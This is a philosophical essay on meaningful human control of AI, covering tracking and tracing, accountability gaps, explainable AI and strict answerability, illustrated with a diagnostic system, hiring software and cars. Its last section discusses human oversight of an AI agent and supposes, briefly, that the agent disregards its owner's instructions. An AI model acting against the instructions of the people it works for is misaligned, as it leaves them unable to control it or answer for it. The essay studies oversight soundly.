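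The 2018 wording of the tracing condition does not require anyone to be able to explain what the system did. That requirement appeared in 2021, when Santoni de Sio and Mecacci wrote that, to remain accountable, a doctor must keep the capacity and the motivation to understand the system and explain her decision to her patients. A doctor who knows the system's general strengths and weaknesses, and accepts that a patient may blame her for its errors, would meet the earlier condition but could fail the later one because she cannot explain a particular decision to a patient.

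### Braking now and getting home safely

A person usually has many reasons at once for what a machine does on her behalf. When a car turns right, the driver may want to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day, and each of these explains the turn. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio placed such reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are simple and close in time to the behaviour. Distal reasons, such as getting home safely, are more general and usually affect the behaviour through proximal ones. The aims of manufacturers and lawmakers and the norms of a society are more distal still. A reason is proximal or distal only relative to the other reasons involved, so when someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, her reason is the most proximal one even though she has to wait about fourteen minutes for the vehicle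 to respond.

A system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. In 2016 a Tesla that was steering itself drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have braked if he had pressed the brake, and it would have given him control if he had taken the wheel. But it did not respond to his distal aim of arriving alive. Its sensors missed the lorry. It also could not detect that he was not going to step in, so it did not pull over. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concluded that more automation can sometimes mean more human control, because a car that could do these things would respond to more of what its driver wanted.

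They also sketched a rule for conflicts between reasons, by which a car follows the most proximal reason that does not clash with a more distal one. This would generally put traffic law above a driver's wish to speed, though they acknowledged that a different rule could favour the driver's freedom. The scale only orders reasons by distance, so someone still has to decide which should take priority.

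The doctor's system easily tracks her proximal reasons, since it classifies a case whenever she asks it to. Her distal reason is to treat people who are ill and leave the others alone, and how well the output tracks that reason depends on what makes the output change. The output might instead track someone else's distal reason. If a manager has set the threshold for a positive result to limit the number of follow-up appointments, then a budget that neither the patient nor the doctor has heard of partly explains the patient's result.

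### The argument in numbered premises

The argument that accountability requires this kind of control has three premises and a conclusion, which are spread over several papers.

1. A person is morally accountable for a piece of conduct only if she can cite reasons that really explain it.
2. When a system carries out the conduct, people's reasons explain what the system did only if the system tracks those reasons.
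3. A person can cite those reasons only if she understands the system and her own part in what it does.
4. Therefore, a person is morally accountable for what a system does only if the system tracks the reasons she cites, and she understands the system and her part in it.

The conclusion is stronger than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, from which it comes, because it requires the person who satisfies tracing to also know the reasons the system tracks. Their account allows a system to track a legislator's reasons while an engineer satisfies tracing. If someone has to answer for the system, the engineer must also know what the legislator's reasons were. The conclusion gives necessary conditions for accountability, not sufficient ones, since a person could meet them all and still refuse to answer.

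Anyone who thinks the doctor owes her patient only her reasons for trusting the system will reject the first premise as applied to the patient's diagnosis.

The second premise is true if we want to know why a system produced this result and not another, which is what the patient wants to know. Suppose a manager tosses a coin to choose between two equally good candidates. This seems to be a counterexample, because the coin tracks nothing but she can fully explain why she tossed it. However, her reasons don't explain why one candidate got the job instead of the other, so the premise still holds for that question.

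A test of tracking also has to compare cases in which no other ground for the same result remains. A scan may show two clear signs of disease, either of which would lead the system to a positive result. If the output is based on one sign and we remove it, the output may stay the same because of the other, even though the first sign explained the original result.

The third premise is the weakest. It is false if "understands the system" means knowing how the system works inside. A passenger who says that the car braked because a child ran into the road may know this is true without knowing how the car detects children. She only needs good evidence that cars of this kind brake for children. Doctors also prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, and can still say why a particular patient should take one.

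In a weaker sense, it means having good grounds to believe that the system responds to these reasons in cases like this one, and knowing where it stops doing so. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts tracking and tracing to scientific research, suggests a way to set the level of understanding required. It makes tracing a matter of understanding by the standards of the particular discipline. By the ordinary standards of medicine, a doctor should know what a blood test detects and what tends to distort its results, but she need not know how the laboratory's equipment is wired. On this reading, the premise is hard to deny, since someone without such grounds would only be guessing at the explanation. But the premise then supports a more modest version of tracing, and leaves open whether the software itself has to be explainable.

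### Whether the account is circular

According to the argument, people need control to be accountable. But tracing, one of the conditions for control, requires people who are aware that they may have to answer and, in its later version, are able to answer. Accountability and control then seem to depend on each other.

The account is not circular, though it can seem so if two abilities are confused. One is the general ability to give reasons, which the doctor had long before the hospital bought the system. She can say why she ordered an X-ray or why she turned down a job. The other is the ability to explain what this system does. In its 2018 form, the tracing condition requires the general ability and some knowledge of the system. If the system also tracks the right reasons, she can learn to explain its results, which the conditions did not assume she could already do.

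The 2021 wording is less helpful because it makes the ability to explain decisions made with the system part of the condition. A doctor whose system meets the condition can then, by definition, answer her patients, and the hospital learns nothing about how to make this happen. It is better to keep the earlier condition and treat the ability to answer as a possible result that somebody has to check for.

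There is also a real loop, but it is one of cause and effect. A doctor who regularly reads scans herself stays able to catch the system's mistakes. Her corrections keep the whole process responsive to the facts, which gives her something she can explain. This is no more illogical than needing to be fit to train and staying fit by training. Conversely, a doctor who only approves outputs loses practice and catches fewer mistakes, so she becomes less able to explain the results.

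Accountability comes before control in the order of justification, because we want people to have control partly so that they can give reasons for their conduct. A hospital therefore cannot prove that it controls its system by pointing to doctors who explain the results fluently, since a fluent explanation may be wrong. It needs a test that does not rely on the doctors' explanations.

### Ten pairs of patients

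In an invented example, the maker of the doctor's system tests it on ten matched pairs of patients. The patients in each pair differ in one medically relevant fact, which is whether a shadow on the lung has grown since last year. The patient whose shadow has grown is ill and the other is healthy, so the system's output should differ between the two patients in all ten pairs, but it differs in only six.

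In those six pairs the system classifies both patients correctly. In the other four it gives both patients the same result, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. It therefore gets sixteen results out of twenty right, or 80 per cent. In general, if the output changes correctly in a share *t* of the pairs, the system's accuracy is (1 + *t*)/2, so a system that ignored the shadow's growth would still be right half the time. The maker could advertise an accuracy of 80 per cent for a system that, in four pairs out of ten, did not respond to the fact that separates the ill from the healthy.

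Six changes in ten pairs are not enough to show that the system responds to the shadow's growth. An output that changed at random in half of all pairs would change in six or more out of ten about 38 per cent of the time. The maker also needs a second set of ten pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as which scanner took the picture, where the output should never change. If it changes in only one of these, the two sets together suggest that the system does respond to the shadow's growth, though unreliably. An output that changed at random would change in at most one pair in about 1 per cent of such tests. It is hard to tell from so few patients how unreliable the system is. With six changes in ten pairs, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26 to 88 per cent.

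Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the threshold should be reasonable for the purpose, and six in ten would be too low for diagnosing lung disease. But the doctor is also part of the system. If she reads the scans herself and corrects three of the four failures without adding new mistakes, the result changes in nine pairs out of ten. If she approves whatever the software produces, the result still changes in only six, so she adds nothing to tracking.

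Her patient also can't tell from a rate of six in ten whether the growth of the shadow made a difference in his case. But suppose that all four failures involved people who had had lung surgery, that further tests confirm the pattern, and that this patient has never had any. She can then tell him that the shadow has grown, that the system reliably responds to this in patients like him, and that growth of this kind is a sign of disease. She can answer his question this way without knowing how the software works. But someone has to find the pattern and tell her about it, which nobody has done in this example.

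| Person | Knows where the system fails | Accepts having to answer for its results | Meets tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | No, only its overall accuracy | Yes | No |
| Hospital manager who bought it | No, only what the sales material claims | No, regards results as a medical matter | No |
| Engineer at the maker | Yes, ran the paired tests | No, regards the diagnosis as the doctor's | No |
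| Head of product at the maker | No, has seen only a summary | Yes | No |

The engineer has the knowledge, and the doctor and the head of product accept the responsibility, but nobody does both. A short conversation with the engineer would change the doctor's last entry to "yes". She would still have no answer for a patient who has had lung surgery, and would have good reason not to rely on the output for him.

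Whether the tracing condition is met depends on what "in a position to understand" means. If the maker had printed the test results deep in a manual that no doctor has time to read, it could claim that the doctor was in a position to understand the system. The condition would then be formally met, but she would be no better able to answer the patient. For accountability, being in a position to understand has to mean that she could realistically have the information by the time the patient asks.

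### Which reasons, and whose

The example rested on an undefended assumption that the growth of the shadow is relevant and the make of the scanner is not. Veluwenkamp criticizes the account for leaving unclear what kind of reason a system should track.

Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the considerations that move a person to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing something. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Much of the literature says that tracking concerns intentions and plans, which are matters of motivation. Veluwenkamp argues that guidance control can't be about motivation. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons all the time, since she wants the drug and believes taking it will satisfy her, but she lacks control because she cannot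 respond to the good reasons she has to stop. If tracking is plausible because guidance control is, then tracking, like guidance control, should concern normative reasons.

One of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own examples shows the ambiguity. In it, a commander seeking an advantage knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. They say the weapon satisfies tracking because it responds to the commander's relevant reasons, even though these are the wrong reasons. This makes sense only if "reasons" means motivating reasons, since there was no adequate normative reason for the attack.

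Tracking faces a further difficulty if it concerns normative reasons. Some reasons belong only to particular people. I have a reason to visit my mother that you don't have, because she is my mother. Other reasons, called agent-neutral, belong to everyone. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, because everyone has a reason to bring about anything that would increase happiness. Veluwenkamp argues that we should be able to use control to identify who is responsible when a system causes harm, and that defenders of the account give tracking an important role in this. But if all reasons are agent-neutral, a system that responds to the doctor's reasons responds equally to the engineer's and the manager's, so tracking can't single out any of them. The account would then be incompatible with utilitarianism and several related theories, which is surprising for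 a set of design requirements.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do use tracking in the way he describes. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, they traced the car's behaviour to Uber's aim of developing its technology on public roads and to the state's aim of attracting technology firms. From this they concluded that Uber, the state and the operator in the car probably all bore some moral responsibility and owed the public an explanation.

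Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, or they could return to motivating reasons and give up the support of guidance control. He prefers the third, in which tracking requires only that the system respond to good reasons, and tracing identifies who is responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* similarly replies that the problem arises only for versions of the account that base responsibility on tracking alone. This is also a good reply for the numbered argument, where tracking ensures there is a reason to cite and tracing ensures there is a person who can cite it.

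But his preferred solution creates a problem for anyone who cares about moral accountability. To account for her conduct, a person must give the reasons on which she acted, which are her motivating reasons. If the diagnostic system picks up a genuine sign of disease that no doctor or engineer has noticed, it responds to a good normative reason for treating the patient, but nobody treats him for that reason, because nobody knows of it. Accountability therefore requires the two kinds of reason to coincide, so that the system responds to considerations that really do count in favour of what it does and that some person also took to count in favour of it. The growing shadow in the doctor's example is such a consideration, because it is a sign of disease and doctors want the system to respond to it because they know this.

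Even then, the reasons may not favour any single course of action. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that such cases are a problem for both tracking and tracing. If it would be just as reasonable to operate on a patient now as to wait three months, there is no correct output for a matched pair to test. The doctor can explain why both options were acceptable, but if the system simply recommends surgery, she has no reason for choosing it over waiting, and the recommendation doesn't supply one. She could still discuss the choice with the patient and let his preferences decide, which would provide a reason that the medical facts did not.

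### Designing for control and measuring it

The requirement that a system "responds to the relevant moral reasons" is too abstract for an engineer to use as a specification. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues proposed four more practical properties in *Meaningful human control* (2021). One of their examples is an employer that uses software to score recorded job interviews by the candidates' facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark, but neither the employer nor the candidates learn how the software calculates the scores.

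The designers should first define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and keep it within them. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather that an automated car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also ask where a system ought to operate, since a tool can be used in ways it should not be, as when a hammer serves as a weapon. They admit that moral limits are the hardest to enforce and will remain blurred. One limit would be clear enough for the doctor's hospital: it should not use the system on patients who have had lung surgery until someone has fixed the fault.

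People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In hiring, this includes what "teamwork" means for a particular job. If the software has learned to associate teamwork with smiling and the employer means something else, even consistent scores will measure the wrong thing.

The third property is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Like the doctor, a hiring manager may have full authority to reject the software's recommendations but lack the ability to judge them, because she signs the list without having assessed anyone.

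Finally, there should be explicit links between what the system does and the decisions of people who are aware of their responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and it should be easy afterwards to find the human decisions that led to any given result. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. It may still not be enough for moral accountability. A log can show that a certain manager set the pass mark at 70 in March, but a rejected candidate who asks why also needs the manager's reasons, which will be in the log only if someone wrote them down.

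The four properties came out of discussions among researchers from engineering, computer science, philosophy and design. They indicate what to look for, but not how much of it is sufficient. More recent work has tried to quantify this, mostly for cars. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a model that estimates how far each person involved with an automated car can exercise meaningful control, and converts the result into a score for tracing. Such a score has to avoid averaging knowledge and sense of responsibility across people. An engineer with full knowledge but no sense of responsibility and a driver with a full sense of responsibility but no knowledge may look adequate together, although neither meets the condition.

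For tracking, the closest thing to the matched pairs is *CARE Drive* (2026), a method for testing models that process images and language to make driving decisions. It checks whether those decisions change systematically with explicit human reasons, without needing access to the model's internals. Success would still leave some doubt about how the model would drive on the road, where it also has to respond to reasons that nobody has stated.

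Suryana (2026), in the Delft doctoral dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, says that designers need ways to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons. Suryana adds that tracking has to work at every stage, from perception and prediction to the control of the vehicle. The Tesla crash illustrates the second point, since a car designed to give its driver's safety the right weight will still hit a lorry it has not detected. The demand to quantify reasons is more questionable. One can measure how often a car gives way to cyclists, but setting a target for that number requires first deciding how much a cyclist's safety matters compared with a driver's time.

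Tracing depends partly on how people see their own role, which a car's behaviour does not reveal. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* therefore combines measurements of driving with drivers' own assessments. Its participants overtake in a simulator, either steering together with the automation or handing control back and forth. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who supervised a system without any meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than people who had a meaningful choice, which is a reason to take such assessments seriously.

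Feeling responsible is only part of tracing, and a person can feel responsible for a system she does not understand. To establish that she can answer for what the system does, a tester would have to ask her why it produced a particular result, then change the facts she mentions and see whether the result changes too. Neither a questionnaire nor a score for control can establish this.

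## Arguments about whether automation leaves no one able to answer

Suppose a tester asks everyone connected with the doctor's system why it classified the patient as ill, and none of them can say. Some philosophers would see nothing new in this, since people have always relied on things they could not explain. Others see a loss and disagree about whether better software could remedy it. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when such systems do harm, the problem is that too many people owe an answer.

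### Where the gap comes from

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace the moral accountability gap mainly to long chains of people and machines, commercial secrecy, and opaque models, of which only the last is new.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about these long chains in 1980, calling them "the problem of many hands". When dozens of officials have shaped a policy, it can be hard to find anyone responsible for the result. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the name covers several difficulties: perhaps nobody is responsible, or somebody is but outsiders can't tell who, and in either case a company can use the confusion to excuse itself. They are discussing blame, but a patient looking for reasons could have the same trouble. The person who knows why the threshold for a positive result is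 so low may have left the company, or may have a job title the patient wouldn't understand.

Firms also kept their methods secret long before they used machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention two motives: fear of industrial espionage and the wish to keep customers dependent on the firm's support. When secrecy is the only obstacle, someone has the answer but won't give it, so a court or a well-drafted contract could make them disclose it.

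When a decision comes from a trained neural network, there may be no one who can be compelled to explain it. In an older program that applied written rules, each rule had an author who could have said why it was there, even if nobody could keep all the rules in mind. But nobody chose the numerical values inside a network that has learned from thousands of scans. An experienced doctor can't always say what made her suspicious of a scan either, but a colleague can look at it and question her, and she can look again.

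### Accidents that are nobody's fault

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), accept that robots will sometimes cause harm for which nobody is culpable. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution, and societies tolerate this. Simpson and Müller would extend the same tolerance to robots, but they require more than that robots save lives overall. The technology must reduce the total risk, keep the risk to each person as small as possible, and fail as rarely as is technologically feasible.

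Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they object that the proposal comes close to assuming what it should prove. Engineers know what reasonable care in building a bridge involves, but lawyers are still arguing about whether anyone can set such a standard for AI. Designers may be unable to tell that a system discriminates, so they can't say whether it meets a standard of fairness. The phrase "technologically feasible" also suggests that experts should set the limit. But in medical negligence cases, courts have been moving away from relying only on what other doctors consider acceptable, partly because a profession's opinion can reflect its own interests.

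The comparison with bridges has another weakness if the concern is moral accountability. When a bridge collapses, its engineers can usually say what loads they designed it for and why they chose the steel, and investigators can examine the wreck. As in the road crash described earlier, everyone may be blameless and still able to explain what they did. Simpson and Müller could therefore be right about blame and still not have addressed the case of the doctor's patient.

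### Whether anything is missing

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that people can extend to new technologies, and in some respects to the machines themselves. Practices do change, but a new practice only determines whom the patient should ask. On Gardner's account, naming someone responsible does not give that person any reasons to cite.

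In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What Is the Problem?*, Peter Königs (2022) challenges anyone who worries about responsibility gaps to say more clearly when they occur and to explain why they would be bad. For moral accountability, it is fairly clear that a gap occurs when someone has a duty to explain their conduct and can't, but it is harder to explain why the gap would be bad.

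Baum and colleagues imagine a company whose automated hiring system rejects April, a Black applicant, because of her race and gender. They give two reasons to care whether anyone is responsible. The first is that a manager who expects blame for bad decisions will take more care over them, though a law that made the company pay could have the same effect with no one to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that a rich company can afford the damages, and that liability usually requires a provable harm. The second reason is justice. Baum and colleagues compare April with Berta, who has suffered a natural disaster. If nobody is responsible for April's rejection, the two women are in the same moral position, which seems wrong because people set up and used the system that rejected April.

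Baum and colleagues consider the reply that April may need only someone who can give her reasons. They think she should also be able to resent someone, but one can doubt that and still accept the comparison with Berta. If the company apologised, paid April and offered her the job, she would still want to know whether the first decision went against her because of her race. There are people it makes sense for her to ask, whereas Berta has no one. The argument rests on an intuition, but Königs would have to explain that intuition away, and pointing out that compensation is available doesn't do so.

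In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either a harm is blameless, so no blame is missing, or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They see the problem as a "control gap", which exists when a machine falls short of the guidance control it ought to imitate and so poses an unacceptable risk.

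Hindriks and Veluwenkamp disagree with Baum and colleagues about cases where no one is to blame. For example, developers often can't test a hiring system for bias against gay applicants, because the data don't record sexual orientation. Even the least biased system possible may treat a few unusual applicants unfairly. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can say that such a harm is unfortunate but leaves no gap. Baum and colleagues think it would still be desirable for someone to bear responsibility for the individual decision. This dispute matters less for moral accountability than it seems to, because an acceptable level of risk doesn't give anyone a reason to cite for that decision. A diagnostic system that was right 99 times in 100 might have no control gap, but a patient's question about the reasons for a diagnosis would be just as hard to answer.

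Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, in *Find the Gap* (2024), call the usual focus on knowledge and control a red herring, because people have only limited knowledge of their own minds and limited control over their actions. They favour the view that people hold one another responsible partly to become better agents. The gap they find is in vulnerability. Two people who call each other to account are vulnerable to each other, whereas a patient is vulnerable to a diagnostic system that nothing he says can hurt.

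If they are right about self-knowledge, the fair comparison is with the same doctor before the hospital bought the system, not with an ideal person who always knows why she acts. She may still have lost something. Even a doctor with a poor grasp of her own reasons can learn from having to state them, since a colleague may notice that they don't fit the scan. She gets no such practice if she only passes on a result. The gap is therefore a matter of degree, and its size depends on how well people explain themselves without machines.

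Most arguments for explainable AI rest on the premise that people need to know what they are doing to be responsible for it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2020), Mark Coeckelbergh added another ground, perhaps the more important one, which is that the people affected by a decision may demand reasons for it. This adds a claim about what the doctor owes and to whom, which Gardner's analysis left open. It doesn't settle how much she has to tell her patient, or whether the software itself has to be explainable before she can.

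### Whether the software has to be explainable

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that explainable algorithms are neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps. They call an algorithm explainable if a user can study and understand how it mathematically turns inputs into outputs. This is not sufficient because a few specialists may be able to work out months later what a system did, even though its users had no idea at the time. The problem of many hands would also remain. To show that explainability isn't always necessary, they describe a commander who has the training to know that a weapon is unpredictable, uses it anyway, and kills civilians unlawfully. Similarly, a car company's manager and the chair of a road safety agency put a car on public roads knowing that no one could adequately predict or explain its behaviour. All three can be accountable and culpable because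 they knew the system was unpredictable when they made their decision.

Baum and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion. They argue that the best way to have someone responsible is often to keep a human in the loop, who receives the system's recommendation with an explanation of it and makes the decision herself.

In Baum and colleagues' version of the hiring case, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects April because an accredited system recommended it. He knows he is rejecting her, but he has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. On a common view, a person is responsible for an action under some description only if she is in a position to know that the description applies. Someone who turns on a light and electrocutes her neighbour because of an unforeseeable wiring fault is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. If the system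 showed Herbert that it had relied on April's college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college and the neighbourhood are historically Black and suspect discrimination. Baum and colleagues admit that an explanation won't help someone who has never heard that software can be biased.

Their more original argument concerns cases where the person and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert, judging for himself, puts April among the top three candidates, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, which Herbert had missed. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. And if the system is useful only when it agrees with him, there is no point in having both Herbert and the system.

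Baum and colleagues concede that it can sometimes help Herbert to follow either the system or his own judgement, whichever has the better record, but some invented figures show how little this helps. Suppose that every candidate is either suitable or unsuitable, that the system is right about 80 per cent of them and Herbert about 70 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree about 38 candidates in 100, and the system will be right in 24 of those cases. Herbert then has a good reason to side with the system, but it is the same reason in every disagreement, so he will always defer and the company will get the 80 per cent accuracy it would have had without him. If explanations let him recognise every disagreement in which he was right, accuracy would rise to 94 per cent. Real explanations would achieve only part of this gain.

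Baum and colleagues want these explanations to take the form of reasons, because that is how people normally settle disagreements. Herbert and the system may differ over a fact, such as how much experience April has, or over what the facts count for. In one example, both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and also as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert agrees that the degree is now worthless but thinks that a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the firm. If the system's only explanation is that it would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he learns that the bribe mattered, but not whether it cancelled a reason for hiring her, gave a reason against, or both. The matched pairs of patients described earlier have the same limitation, since they show that a fact changes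 the output but not what part it plays.

Much of the disagreement between the two pairs of claims comes from differences in terminology. Baum and colleagues use "accountability" to mean being a fitting target of praise or blame, and they note that their gap is largely what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the culpability gap. The examples are compatible on blame. The commander is culpable because he knew that the weapon was unpredictable, and Herbert is not culpable, because he had good reason to trust an accredited system. Both sides also qualify their claims. Baum and colleagues claim only that a human with an explanation is one good solution, and sometimes the best or only one. They would allow fully automated cars, and accept the resulting gap, when there is no time to hand over control and explain why, but they would not allow this for lethal weapons.

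A disagreement about reasons remains, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own views on it are in some tension. Their tracing condition, as presented in 2021, requires the relevant people to understand how the AI works, and their example is the doctor. If this means understanding the mathematics that connects inputs to outputs, then explainability is necessary after all in the case they use to introduce the gap. If it means only knowing what the system can do and where it fails, including that it is opaque, their views are consistent. But then the doctor is in the same position as the commander, who can explain why he used the weapon but cannot tell the victims' families why it fired on these people.

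The understanding that the doctor could get from the matched pairs and her own medical knowledge falls between these two readings. It takes no mathematics, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are right that explainability in their strict sense isn't necessary. But it is still an explanation of the result, and without an explanation she can't answer her patient. One could also come from software that gives reasons, and sometimes she could read the scan herself.

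Software can also give the wrong reasons for its recommendations. Baum and colleagues say that an explanation should mention information that actually contributed to the recommendation. Since nobody can read such information directly from a large network, they suggest building a simpler model that gives much the same results for similar cases and taking the reasons from that. But the simpler model can reach the same results from different information. If patients with growing shadows also tend to be older, it might use age where the original used the shadow. The doctor would then give her patient a plausible but false reason for the recommendation.

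### Owing an answer without being at fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Kiener uses the case to argue for what he calls strict moral answerability, the idea that a person can owe an answer for a harm without having done anything wrong. On his account, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and was obliged to guard against harm of that kind. Everyone who drives is obliged to guard against hitting pedestrians, so the driver must answer to the child's family. He may have little to say except that he took care and that the accident was outside his control. Kiener thinks he owes the family this answer even if they already know it.

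The argument builds on another idea of Gardner's, that a reason doesn't vanish when we fail to do what it favours. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. Kiener extends this to people who did everything they should have. The driver took precautions to protect pedestrians, but a pedestrian still died. If he shrugged and called it bad luck, he would disrespect the family and so harm them again. The next best thing he can do is answer them. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

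Shoemaker, who ties answerability to a person's judgment about reasons, says this driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects no judgment of his that he could defend or revise. Someone who agrees can still condemn the shrug, perhaps as a failure of decency rather than responsibility, like a guest's failure to offer condolences. But Kiener's description is more convincing, whatever we call what the driver owes. A guest who stays silent is only rude, whereas the driver would wrong the family if they asked how fast he was driving and whether he was watching the road and he refused to tell them.

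AI systems put more people in the driver's position. Kiener imagines Carol, who designs a car's software to speed up on clear roads, and Dan, who owns the car and has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, the car accelerates, the tyres lose their grip, and the car crashes. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash, and neither person was at fault. Kiener holds that both are answerable for the whole crash, because involving more people doesn't reduce each person's responsibility. A smaller contribution may weaken the obligation to answer, or make it sensible to ask someone else first, but it doesn't remove it.

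Kiener excludes people whose work made no difference to what happened. In another version, Dan's settings make the car accelerate, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same if Dan's settings had not. Only Dan has to answer, since the fault in Carol's system had no effect. But testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants will often have contributed something. He concludes that there is an abundance of responsibility, which creates a dilemma. Nobody has the means to hold all these people answerable, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. One way out is for somebody suitable to volunteer, since accepting her offer does not wrong her.

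This changes our view of who owes an answer, but not of who has one. In the foggy crash, the family could piece together a decent explanation from what Carol and Dan each know. If a neural network had read the sensors, Carol could still describe how she tested it, Dan could explain his tyres, and the regulator could produce the certificate. But nobody, including anyone who volunteered to answer, could say why the network mistook that gap in the fog for a clear road. Each would have given part of the answer they owe, and the family's question would still be open. So there can be a moral accountability gap even when many people have a duty to answer.

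Kiener could reply that he never promised such reasons, since he says that answerability is different from explainability and that an answer need not be detailed. That seems right for the lorry driver, because the family wants to know about him, but April wants to know about the decision. Her case also tests his suggestion that a good practice of answering would leave little need for blame, which he would keep for cases where the answers reveal a fault. If nobody can explain the decision, no answer will reveal whether there was a fault.

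Kiener's condition also applies only to harm. If the doctor's patient was correctly diagnosed and successfully treated, no one is strictly answerable to him. This is no objection to Kiener's theory, since he offers a sufficient condition and not a necessary one, but the patient's claim needs another basis.

### The secretary agent

In September 2026 Kiener, Kevin Baum, Markus Langer and Johann Laux applied strict answerability to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal. In their example, from *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the leader of a research group lets an agent manage her professional correspondence. This secretary agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She would save no time if she approved each action, but would notice problems too late if she only looked at summaries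 afterwards.

So she sets the agent's priorities beforehand, in what Kiener and his co-authors call a normative agenda. It sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Much of it comes from her roles as a supervisor, a colleague and an employee with duties of confidentiality. From time to time she reviews what the agent has done and revises the agenda.

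The need for revision shows up in patterns across decisions. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a good local reason, such as the slot being taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week they lose out to journalists and collaborators who booked earlier. The group leader considers mentoring one of her main duties and would never have chosen this outcome. She may not have known that she needed to write this priority down.

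Suppose a student who has lost her supervision complains. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the student should ask whether the agenda was adequate to the group leader's role as supervisor, and whether the group leader checked and revised it as often as the risks required. It would be a mistake to ask whether the group leader foresaw this particular refusal, since she gave up that kind of control when she delegated the work. The group leader may have a justification, or an excuse such as that she could not reasonably have known about the gap in her instructions. If she has neither, she is open to blame.

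Under strict answerability, the group leader has to answer even if her agenda was faultless. Shoemaker objects that a person must have had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did, and that she had none if the harm was unforeseeable. Kiener distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The group leader could not stop this refusal when it happened, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against refusals of this kind, and taking precautions is already a way of responding to the reasons against the harm.

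### Answering for instructions and answering for acts

A human secretary could have treated the students in the same way. The student could then ask her supervisor why she gave those instructions and the secretary why he applied them as he did. If an AI agent makes the decisions, the supervisor can still explain why she gave the instructions, but no one can answer for how they were applied unless the agent can give reasons of its own. Whether the supervisor answers for the refusal by answering for the agenda therefore depends on how much of the refusal the agenda explains.

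Sometimes a person's instruction fully explains what an automated agent does. If a group leader tells the agent to refuse all interviews during exam week, and it refuses a journalist for that reason, she can tell him exactly why, because her reason for the instruction is also the reason for the refusal.

But *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that an agenda can't be a complete list of rules. A fact that favours an action in one case may count against it in another, and cases keep arising that nobody foresaw. So the agent will often have to weigh considerations that the agenda mentions but doesn't rank. When the student asks why a collaborator's meeting mattered more than hers, the supervisor can say that she told the agent to consider both, but not why it favoured the collaborator. If she reads the log afterwards and approves, she has found a reason for letting the refusal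 stand, but nobody refused the student for that reason.

The agent may also disregard the agenda. In that case, Kiener and his co-authors hold the provider answerable if the group leader did her part. The provider can say that the system failed, and perhaps show how often it fails, but like the group leader, it may be unable to explain why the agent disregarded the agenda.

They see part of the problem. They say that the student is still owed an answer even if her supervisor can't reconstruct what the agent weighed. They also require the system to keep enough of the reasoning behind each action for someone to compare it with the agenda. If those records were faithful and readable, the supervisor could answer for most refusals as well as for her own instructions. But she would then need an explanation of what the software did, which strict answerability seemed at first to make unnecessary.

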